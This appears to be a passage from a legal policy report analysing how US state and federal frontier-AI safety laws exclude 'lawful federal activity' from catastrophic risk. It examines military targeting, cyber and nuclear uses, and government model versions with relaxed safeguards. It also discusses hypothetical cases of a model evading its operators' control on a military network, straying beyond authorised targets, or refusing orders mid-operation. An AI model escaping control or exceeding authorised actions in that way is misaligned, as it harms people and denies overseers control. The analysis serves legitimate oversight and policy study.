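New York's office has more room than any California agency to work around the exclusion. It can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, which the text does not limit to catastrophic risk. The office could not rewrite the definition, but it could arguably require developers to disclose whether they supply the government with a version of a model that has different safeguards. In its annual reports, which start in 2028, the office may also recommend changes to any part of the act, including the exclusion. California's yearly review does not cover the exclusion.

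Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts with the office, and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement has no exception for federal customers, although the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. An amendment removed those in the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees can still use section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects people who report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 does not exclude federal activity. An engineer who thinks a military deployment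 is lawful but dangerous may therefore be better protected in New York than under SB 53 in California.

### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to those of California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists lawful federal activity among the exclusions that all three laws share.

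The main addition is an annual independent audit. Large developers must have an outsider assess their compliance with the law and must publish a redacted report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The act also protects whistleblowers and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The audit is unlikely to fill the gap left by the exclusion, because a developer can ignore the risks of lawful military use and still comply with the law.

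Illinois also allows federal rules to replace more of its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting, while Illinois's provision extends to risk assessment and audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must designate federal requirements that are equivalent or stricter. A federal law with the same exclusion could qualify, because it would not omit anything Illinois requires.

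### Bills in Congress

The main House bill on frontier models excludes the activities of federal agencies, even though Congress can regulate those agencies directly and is not subject to the constitutional limits that give states a reason to exclude them.

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens after a developer deploys a model. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the draft would federalise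 the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likened the draft's transparency duties to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft therefore probably contained the federal exclusion as well, and its successor does contain it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that successor, H.R. 9925, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Section 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes risk arising from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions the exclusion but doesn't explain it. The sponsors may have copied the exclusion from the states, or they may not have wanted the Commerce Department, which would administer the act, to supervise the military.

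The exclusion would have larger consequences in this bill than in the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That term builds on the main definition, so the Secretary could not use this power against a danger that came only from lawful military activity. The same limit would apply to the licensed outside organisations that would assess how well the very largest developers control catastrophic risk.

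Other parts of the bill would give the federal government more information about military models than California or New York will receive:

- **Incidents.** Developers would have to report any loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours. The state laws require a report of these events only if someone is hurt.
- **Secret deployments.** A developer could delay publishing its transparency report on a model it supplied under national-security confidentiality, but only if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment.
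- **Redactions.** Whenever a developer redacted a published document, the department would receive the full text.

The rule on secret deployments shows how a legislature can protect military secrets while keeping some oversight. By contrast, California's contract-conflict clause can mean that no regulator receives the report. However, the risk assessments under the FRONTIER Act could omit the risks of lawful federal use.

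Section 9 of the bill as introduced would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because they fall outside the three areas.

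The exclusion also affects this preemption clause, which defines its first two areas by reference to catastrophic risk. In this bill, that term does not include risk from lawful federal activity. Read literally, the clause would block a state from requiring disclosure of other catastrophic risks but not of risks from lawful military use. A court might reject that reading, since Congress is unlikely to have wanted states to regulate only the part of the subject that most concerns the federal government. A state would also still face the constitutional limits on interfering with federal operations.

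On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the bill's Section 9 into "floor preemption", so that more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Neither account mentions a change to the federal exclusion, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

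Under a federal floor, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would continue to apply where they are stricter. A state that deleted the exclusion from its own law would have a good argument that the law was now more protective and that the federal act therefore did not displace it. The current bill expires with this Congress in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

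In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The negotiators had not yet published any text, so it was unclear whether the bill would cover models built for the military.

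## Four federal uses tested against the definition

The exclusion of lawful federal activity matters only for activity that the rest of the definition of catastrophic risk would otherwise cover. One way to identify such activity is to set the exclusion aside and test individual federal uses against the remaining text, which requires harm on the statutory scale and one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

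The tests below assume that the use is lawful, because the exclusion covers only lawful activity, and that the developer is large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply. The answers would be much the same under New York law.

### Targeting and planning with human approval

The best-known military uses of a frontier model are Claude's roles in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela and the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. The evidence about them is uneven.

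On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but two sources told Axios the same thing. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation, according to WRGA News.

Officials later came close to confirming it. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the operation had used Anthropic's model. Michael said he then worried about a refusal in "the next fight like this one". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what is probably the same episode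 without naming the operation. It records as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

Claude therefore very likely had some part in the raid, but none of these accounts explains what it did. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was no more specific, writing that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

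More is known about Claude's use in the Iran campaign. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with Maven said that Maven, with Claude running inside it, helped find and rank targets in real time. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

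The sources for Claude's role are anonymous. Officials who spoke publicly confirmed the use of AI but tended not to name the model. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how commanders could use one Maven screen to choose a target and a way to strike it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports both statements and a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Soufan Center (2026) thought Claude had probably been used within Maven, but inferred this from the Venezuela reports and Palantir's known links with the Pentagon.

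Sources also disagree about how much Claude contributed. Klare writes that merging Claude with Maven in late 2024 gave users better targeting options, and that the combined system can produce and rank lists of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and doesn't recommend targets itself. Many of those parts predate large language models.

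The disagreement matters under SB 53 because the developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm. The disagreement may be impossible to settle for any particular strike. When Airwars investigated a death in American strikes in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

Even if Claude's contribution was material, these uses would mostly fall outside the definition. Some of the operations were deadly enough to meet its death threshold. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, and a single strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170. But nobody has reported that Claude helped make a listed weapon or escaped anyone's control. The remaining category is conduct without meaningful human oversight, and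 Defense One notes that department policy still requires humans to select every target.

A critic could reply that human approval is sometimes a formality. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warns that officers may simply rely on the machine's output. The critic could cite the Minab strike. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not recorded the change. Defense One concludes that the system produced targets faster than people could check them. But officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology, and Klare considers the role of AI unclear.

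If officers had only seconds to approve each target, a court might decide that their oversight was not "meaningful". But the model's own conduct would still have to be equivalent to one of the listed crimes. A human analyst who passed on an out-of-date map or ranked targets for a lawful attack would not usually be guilty of any of these crimes.

The list of crimes also excludes most lawful killings by a fully autonomous weapon, and it omits destruction of property. If a model on its own initiative sent drones to destroy an empty refinery worth $2 billion, the attack would not qualify under this part of the definition.

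### Cyber operations with little supervision

The definition covers cyberattacks whether or not they are crimes, so being lawful takes a cyber operation outside the definition only if the exclusion applies.

Military and intelligence agencies already use frontier models for this work, or are preparing to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. In May, Politico reported that Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which share a commander, had set up a joint task force to put commercial models on their most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises that report and quotes a former deputy head of Cyber Command, who said such tools were becoming essential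 for both attack and defence.

The most specific evidence concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. That use could include breaking into networks in China or Iran. It was not clear whether the engineers took part in live operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* repeats the central claim without independently confirming it.

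Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency could no longer use the newer version. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which stopped using Anthropic's products in October, so the NSA may now depend on other companies. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported the agency's interest in other companies' models in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

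None of these reports establishes how closely people supervise the models. If an operator approves each step, the operation falls outside the definition and the exclusion makes no difference. If a commander approves an objective and leaves a group of agents to find their own way into a network, whether the definition applies depends on what "meaningful" requires. Approval at the start is a form of oversight, but it seems a weak one when nobody can follow what the agents do next or stop them in time. Without the exclusion, a cautious developer would assume that such an operation was covered. The definition also includes foreseeable risks, so the developer would have to consider how the agency might reasonably use the model, as well as its current use.

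Most operations would still fall below the threshold of harm. Spying rarely kills anyone, and quietly copying files may not count as a "cyberattack", a term SB 53 does not define. But an attack that destroys data could exceed $1 billion in damage without breaking any machinery, because the text that AGORA archives defines property as "tangible or intangible". The NotPetya malware, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

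Suppose the US government's AI agents lawfully attacked a foreign network with little supervision, and their malware spread to hospitals in California. The developer would ordinarily have had to assess that risk before deploying the model, but the exclusion probably lets it leave the risk out, because the attack was the government's own act even if its effects went further than planned. If the agents had ignored their orders and chosen new targets, the case would look more like an escape from control.

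### Nuclear, chemical and biological work

Expert help with a listed weapon can meet the definition even if it is supervised and lawful. The definition therefore applies as much to helping a federal laboratory scientist who checks every answer as to helping a terrorist who follows the model's answers blindly.

The United States lawfully builds and maintains nuclear weapons, mainly through the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). There is little public evidence of the NNSA's work with frontier models. In March 2026, after the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The orders show that the NNSA was funding work with Claude, but not that any of it concerned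 weapons.

If a developer did supply a model for warhead design, an accident during production might injure more than 50 people, and the use of a finished weapon would kill far more. Applying the threshold of harm could still be difficult, because the developer could object that a detonation years later was too remote from the model's help to form a "single incident" with it. But by that reasoning, the definition would also leave out help to a terrorist who waited a year before releasing a pathogen, which the legislature surely meant to cover. A better objection is that one model's contribution to a large weapons programme may not be material. Expert help with a central design problem probably would be, and the outcome would then depend on the exclusion.

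For chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, there is no lawful weapons programme for the exclusion to cover, because treaties and federal criminal law prohibit the United States from developing either. Agencies may still study dangerous agents to develop vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, and some of that research involves making small quantities of them. SB 53 doesn't define "weapon", so whether this counts as creating one depends on whether the word refers to a substance's purpose or its capacity to kill. Purpose is the more natural test, and under it defensive research would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even without the exclusion.

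A civilian science agency might want a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the same court. A similar change for a weapons laboratory could let a model give more help than any public user could get. The exclusion would let the developer leave that extra risk out of its assessment.

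### A model that evades control on a military network

Evading control also meets the definition if the harm is large enough, even when the model is supervised and no crime is involved. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer could hardly call such an event unforeseeable.

On a classified network, the user's control matters more than the developer's. The Northern District court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. The company therefore could not have switched Claude off for an agency that had lost control of it. Anthropic's influence over the model's behaviour came from its training of the model before delivery.

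Without the exclusion, the developer would have to assess this risk whenever an agency might connect the model to something that could do enough damage, such as weapons or power systems. The exclusion removes that duty only if the escape counts as "activity of the federal government". The case for the narrow reading, under which it does not count, is stronger when a model acts against its orders.

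An act does not become the government's merely because someone uses government equipment to do it. In *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), the Supreme Court held that when a federal officer exceeds the powers a statute gives him, his actions are his own rather than the government's. A soldier who steals a tank and drives it through a town is not carrying out federal activity, although the army owns the tank and trained the soldier. The same principle, that the government acts through conduct it has authorised, applies to a model. The comparison is imperfect, because the law cannot hold a model responsible in the government's place, as it can a soldier.

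The word "lawful" is a further obstacle for a developer that wants to rely on the exclusion. Even if the model's conduct counted as the government's, some law would have to permit it, and it is hard to see which law would permit a model to disable a power grid against its operators' instructions.

The developer could argue for the broad reading, under which the exclusion also covers accidents, but that reading treats the escape as the agency's conduct even though the agency was trying to prevent it. The argument is also less convincing when the model's training caused the escape, since the developer controlled the training. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply, and the developer must assess the risk, though no court has ruled on this.

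Some cases would be harder to classify. An agent lawfully ordered to disable one network might attack a neighbouring network because that was the quickest way to do it. The government would have authorised the goal but not the attack on the second network. A developer would have a better claim to the exclusion here than after a complete escape, because the harm came from the model's attempt to follow an order.

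The Defense Department has worried more about a model that refuses an order. Michael feared this after the Venezuela raid, and the concern became part of the contract dispute with Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the department's measures against the company in September 2026, finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the military needed.

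If a model's refusal in the middle of an operation led to more than 50 deaths, there would be only a weak argument that the model had evaded its user's control, because "evading" is an odd word for a limit that the developer deliberately built in. Even if that argument succeeded, the exclusion would probably not help the developer, since the danger would come from the company's design choice and not from anything the government did.

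### What the exclusion adds to the definition's other limits

The exclusion matters most for unsupervised cyber operations and nuclear weapons work. It makes almost no difference for targeting and planning, which have attracted the most public attention, because human approval and the list of crimes already keep those uses outside the definition. Repealing the exclusion would not require a developer to assess how its model might contribute to another strike like the one on Minab.

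The result for targeting is fairly secure because it would hold even if a court decided that hurried approval was not meaningful oversight. The other results depend more on contested readings, listed in the last column of the table.

| Use | Elements met | Result without the exclusion | Result with the exclusion | Contested reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting and planning with human approval | Scale of harm | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Whether hurried approval is "meaningful" oversight |
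| Cyber operation by agents with little supervision | Cyberattack; little or no oversight; scale, if the damage is great enough | Covered | Not covered | How much oversight is "meaningful"; what counts as a "cyberattack" |
| Nuclear weapons work in a federal laboratory | Expert help with a listed weapon; scale, in a serious accident or if the weapon is used | Probably covered | Not covered | Whether the model's contribution is material |
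| Defensive chemical or biological research | Expert help, but probably not with a weapon | Probably outside the definition | Outside the definition | Whether "weapon" depends on purpose |
| Model that evades its user's control on a military network | Evasion of control; scale, if the model can reach critical systems | Covered | Probably still covered | Whether an escape is "activity of the federal government" |

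## Government versions of models, and what developers disclose about them

SB 53's exclusion has the most effect in nuclear weapons work and lightly supervised cyber operations, where an agency might want a model that refuses fewer requests than the public product. Developers already supply government versions, which are models or configurations with different training, safeguards or usage rules. The public knows more about some companies' versions than others', mostly from what the companies themselves disclose.

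### How they differ from the public products

Anthropic has been the most explicit about changing the model itself. It announced Claude Gov in June 2025, when agencies were already using it on classified systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using some languages and interpreting cybersecurity data. The lower refusal rate may be less alarming than it sounds, because a document marked secret may have been leaked if someone pastes it into a public model, but an intelligence analyst handles such documents all day. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether the models also refuse fewer requests about weapons or hacking.

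The usage rules can differ too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies. The company has gone well beyond that example by permitting offensive cyber operations.

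Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy told the court that the company could update a deployed model only if the government and its cloud provider approved, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic also could not see users' prompts, so it relied on its own tests before delivery, and on whatever the customer chose to share, to know how Claude Gov behaved.

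It is less clear whether OpenAI provides a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. In 2025 The Washington Times reported that the company's new government programme would offer custom models for national security. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a "custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", and said that the department's data would stay in a government environment and would not be used to train public models. Two days later Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails.

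Both accounts could be true if OpenAI customised the hosting and features but did not change the model. The portal lacked some features of the commercial products. In September, one official complained to Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox.

OpenAI says it kept more control on classified networks than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances support the work. The company says it does not supply "guardrails off" models, and that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

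If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI could detect some misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. But OpenAI didn't explain whether its staff can read prompts that a classifier flags, or what they are allowed to do if an officer objects to a refusal.

A contract document casts some doubt on this account. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one clause called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. However, The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and nothing on the documents identified them as drafts. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The document is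 good evidence of what the department wanted, but it remains unresolved whether OpenAI ever agreed to it.

Less is public about Google and xAI. Albergotti reported that both had accepted the "all lawful uses" term and "even removed some model-level restrictions". Neither company responded to his questions. OpenAI has similarly claimed that other labs "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company in that passage, and it had a commercial interest in contrasting itself with competitors. Neither account identifies the restrictions. They might have stopped the models from discussing battlefield injuries or from writing malware, which have very different implications for catastrophic risk.

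The contracts that The Intercept obtained don't settle the matter. Biddle found a section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, but the government had redacted all of the section's text. He found no such section in the released documents for Google or xAI, though the government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, which might contain one.

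Developers give even less detail about testing. Anthropic says that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but the announcement includes no separate results. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official describes security checks on the military ChatGPT by two federal agencies, rather than by the developer. One agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the department's first AI centre, complained to DefenseScoop that officials had said too little about testing, and wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their raw model weights. A customer that holds the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, and so could make its own government version.

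### When a government version needs its own report

A government version needs its own transparency report only if it is a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and only if supplying it counts as deployment. If the act had been in force, developers might have used the exception for development and evaluation to cover the prototypes they agreed to build in July 2025. The exception could not plausibly cover ChatGPT or Grok on GenAI.mil, where millions of people can use them for everyday work.

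Versions of Claude Gov that agencies received before 1 January 2026 needed no report, but a new or substantially modified version that Anthropic supplied after that date would have needed one.

The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, the text that AGORA archives requires each large developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, so each developer sets its own criterion. The Attorney General could sue a developer that ignored its criterion, but would find it harder to challenge a criterion that was merely lenient.

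The act also refers to a modified version of a *model*, and many safeguards are not part of the model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or it can put a separate filter in front of an unchanged model. The definition of a frontier model mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which suggests that the drafters had changes to the model itself in mind. On that reading, switching off a filter for one customer would not require a new report, even if it had the same practical effect as retraining. The Attorney General could reply that courts must read the act liberally and that a "version" in ordinary speech includes the safeguards that come with it, but the first reading fits the text better.

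| Change for a government customer | New transparency report? |
|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model on military data or tasks | Yes, if the change is substantial |
| Developer retrains the model to refuse less | Yes, if the change is substantial |
| Developer removes a filter outside the model | Probably not |
| Agency connects the model to classified data or new tools | Probably not |
| Contract relaxes the usage rules | No |
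| Agency retrains an open model itself | No |

A developer can leave a usage rule for one agency out of the public model's report because the rule is not "generally applicable". That could change if the government version needed its own report. A rule that bound every user of Claude Gov would arguably be generally applicable to that model, even though only a few agencies could use it. The developer would then have to publish the rule or justify redacting it. A company that prefers to keep its government terms private therefore has a reason to treat the government version as a minor variant that needs no separate report.

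### What the frameworks need to say

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control, and describes mitigations and the company's response to incidents.

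These categories follow the statute closely. They describe what a model might do rather than who uses it, so a company can apply them to a government version without naming it. A reader can't learn from a list of risks whether the company tested the version that an agency received.

A company can benefit from the federal exclusion without repeating it in its framework. If the company promises there to assess "catastrophic risk" and doesn't mention the government, the natural reading is that the term has its statutory meaning and that the company has promised only what the statute requires.

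To tell whether an assessment covered government customers, an outsider would need to know whether the company included government versions, whether it tested them with safeguards relaxed as much as they are for those customers, and whether it left out any risk because of the exclusion. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to answer any of these questions in a framework or system card. A developer could answer the last question in a sentence without revealing anything about a classified system.

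### Whether one assessment can serve every customer

Developers have a reasonable case for assessing a model only once. The public is in many ways the most dangerous customer because anyone can sign up, including criminals and foreign spies, while agencies vet their staff and run the models on closed networks. Developers can argue that a model safe enough for the public should be safe enough for a government that answers to Congress and the courts. A second assessment would also be difficult for a company that can't access the network where its model runs. Anthropic's assurance that Claude Gov had the same safety testing as its other models makes the most sense if one accepts this case.

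The argument works well for capability tests, which measure what a model can do. If a developer asks a model to break into a practice network or correct the faults in a laboratory procedure, the score does not depend on who might later use that skill. A developer can also test a version it has trained not to refuse, to estimate the most that any customer could get out of the model, including an agency whose version has relaxed safeguards. Nuclear work is a partial exception, because only people with clearances can judge some of the answers.

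But a decision to release a model usually rests on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. Suppose a model can produce a working cyberattack in half of all attempts, and a filter stops 99 out of 100 such requests. A member of the public would get a working attack about once in 200 requests, while an agency using the model without the filter would get one about every second request. A capability test would give the same result for both versions, even though the agency's is a hundred times more likely to provide a working attack.

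Anthropic's assurance is ambiguous for the same reason. Claude Gov is designed to refuse less, so if one of the tests measured refusals to handle classified material, the government version should have scored differently from the public one. The use of the same tests doesn't show what score Anthropic considered acceptable for each customer.

Military data and tools can also change what a model can do. Biddle's documents show that the four companies with 2025 contracts could receive datasets for measuring performance on military tasks, along with briefings on operations and threats. The aim of the contracts was "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A model refined this way could be more capable than the version the developer originally tested. Even an unchanged model could do more damage if an agency gave it stolen passwords and a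 map of a foreign network, which few members of the public could supply.

A model's reliability depends on the task. In its complaint against the government, Anthropic said that, in its judgment, Claude could not "safely or reliably" be used for autonomous lethal warfare, though the company was willing to supply the same family of models for intelligence work. Anthropic had an interest in winning the case, but it held to this judgment even when that meant losing a major customer. If Anthropic is right, no single reliability score could show that a model is fit for every federal use.

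A test may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If an agent had one chance in 10,000, each time it ran, of leaving the network it was told to attack, a developer that tested 300 runs would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. An agency that made 1,000 runs a day would expect about three a month. Public products run at a larger scale than this, but it is unusual to have so many runs in which one failure could disable a hospital or a power station.

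To test for any of this before deployment, a developer needs to know roughly what the customer plans to do with the model, not which targets it will choose. The 2025 contracts provided for briefings on the planned uses. Under its February amendment, OpenAI would also place engineers with the military, who could work as close to operations as a combatant command. A developer can object that it doesn't know enough about how the military uses its models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in the Minab school strike, but an assessment before deployment doesn't require that knowledge.

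The same contracts scheduled "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the companies would tell the department about dangers that their current and future models might pose. The companies had agreed to give the department a kind of risk analysis that SB 53 does not require for lawful federal uses. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that such forecasts had so far included little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the assessments that SB 53 does require.

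Time is a more practical obstacle. Khlaaf pointed out in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts' schedules allowed. A developer that tested every government version in realistic conditions would deliver it later, and a competitor that skipped the tests might win the work. The developer could reduce the delay by testing only what had changed since the public assessment, such as a missing filter or a new set of tools.

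The exclusion excuses a developer from much of this further testing, but not all of it. Theft and illegal use remain within the definition, and a government version that refuses less would give a spy with a stolen login, or a criminal employee, more help than the public product would. The developer must therefore account for the weaker safeguards when it assesses those risks, even if it ignores everything the agency itself might lawfully do.

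## Federal testing of models used for defence and intelligence

SB 53's exclusion would do little harm if federal agencies assessed the risks that it lets developers ignore. In some ways they are better placed to do so. The Defense Department knows what it plans to do with a model, can watch the model run on a classified network, and can order a unit to stop using it. A developer often can do none of these things. But federal assessments can make up for the exclusion only if the rules require agencies to look for the dangers in SB 53's definition, and if the agencies follow those rules. Many of the rules changed in 2026, and some replacements were not due until that autumn.

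### Weapons that select their own targets

The Department of Defense's most demanding rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside what the officials approved.

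Unlike the senior review, the directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. They must also break off an attack or ask the operator for instructions if they cannot stay within the operator's intended limits. SB 53 sets no comparable standard for how a developer tests a model.

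Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt from the senior review. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A defence authorisation provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, partly addresses this problem by requiring the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers.

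Most military uses of language models fall outside the directive because it applies only to weapons. When Maven ranks targets for an officer who then orders a strike, it is most naturally seen as a planning tool. If a contractor built the same model into a drone to point out targets to its operator, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon and the testing rules would apply. The drone would need the senior review only if it could attack without waiting for the operator's choice.

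Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not release it. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the two statements can both be true.

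The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, which is the bigger problem for defenders of the exclusion. It also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories or the CIA. The directive therefore covers neither lightly supervised cyber operations nor nuclear weapons work, the two uses for which SB 53's exclusion makes the most difference.

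The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update it. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

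### AI outside weapons

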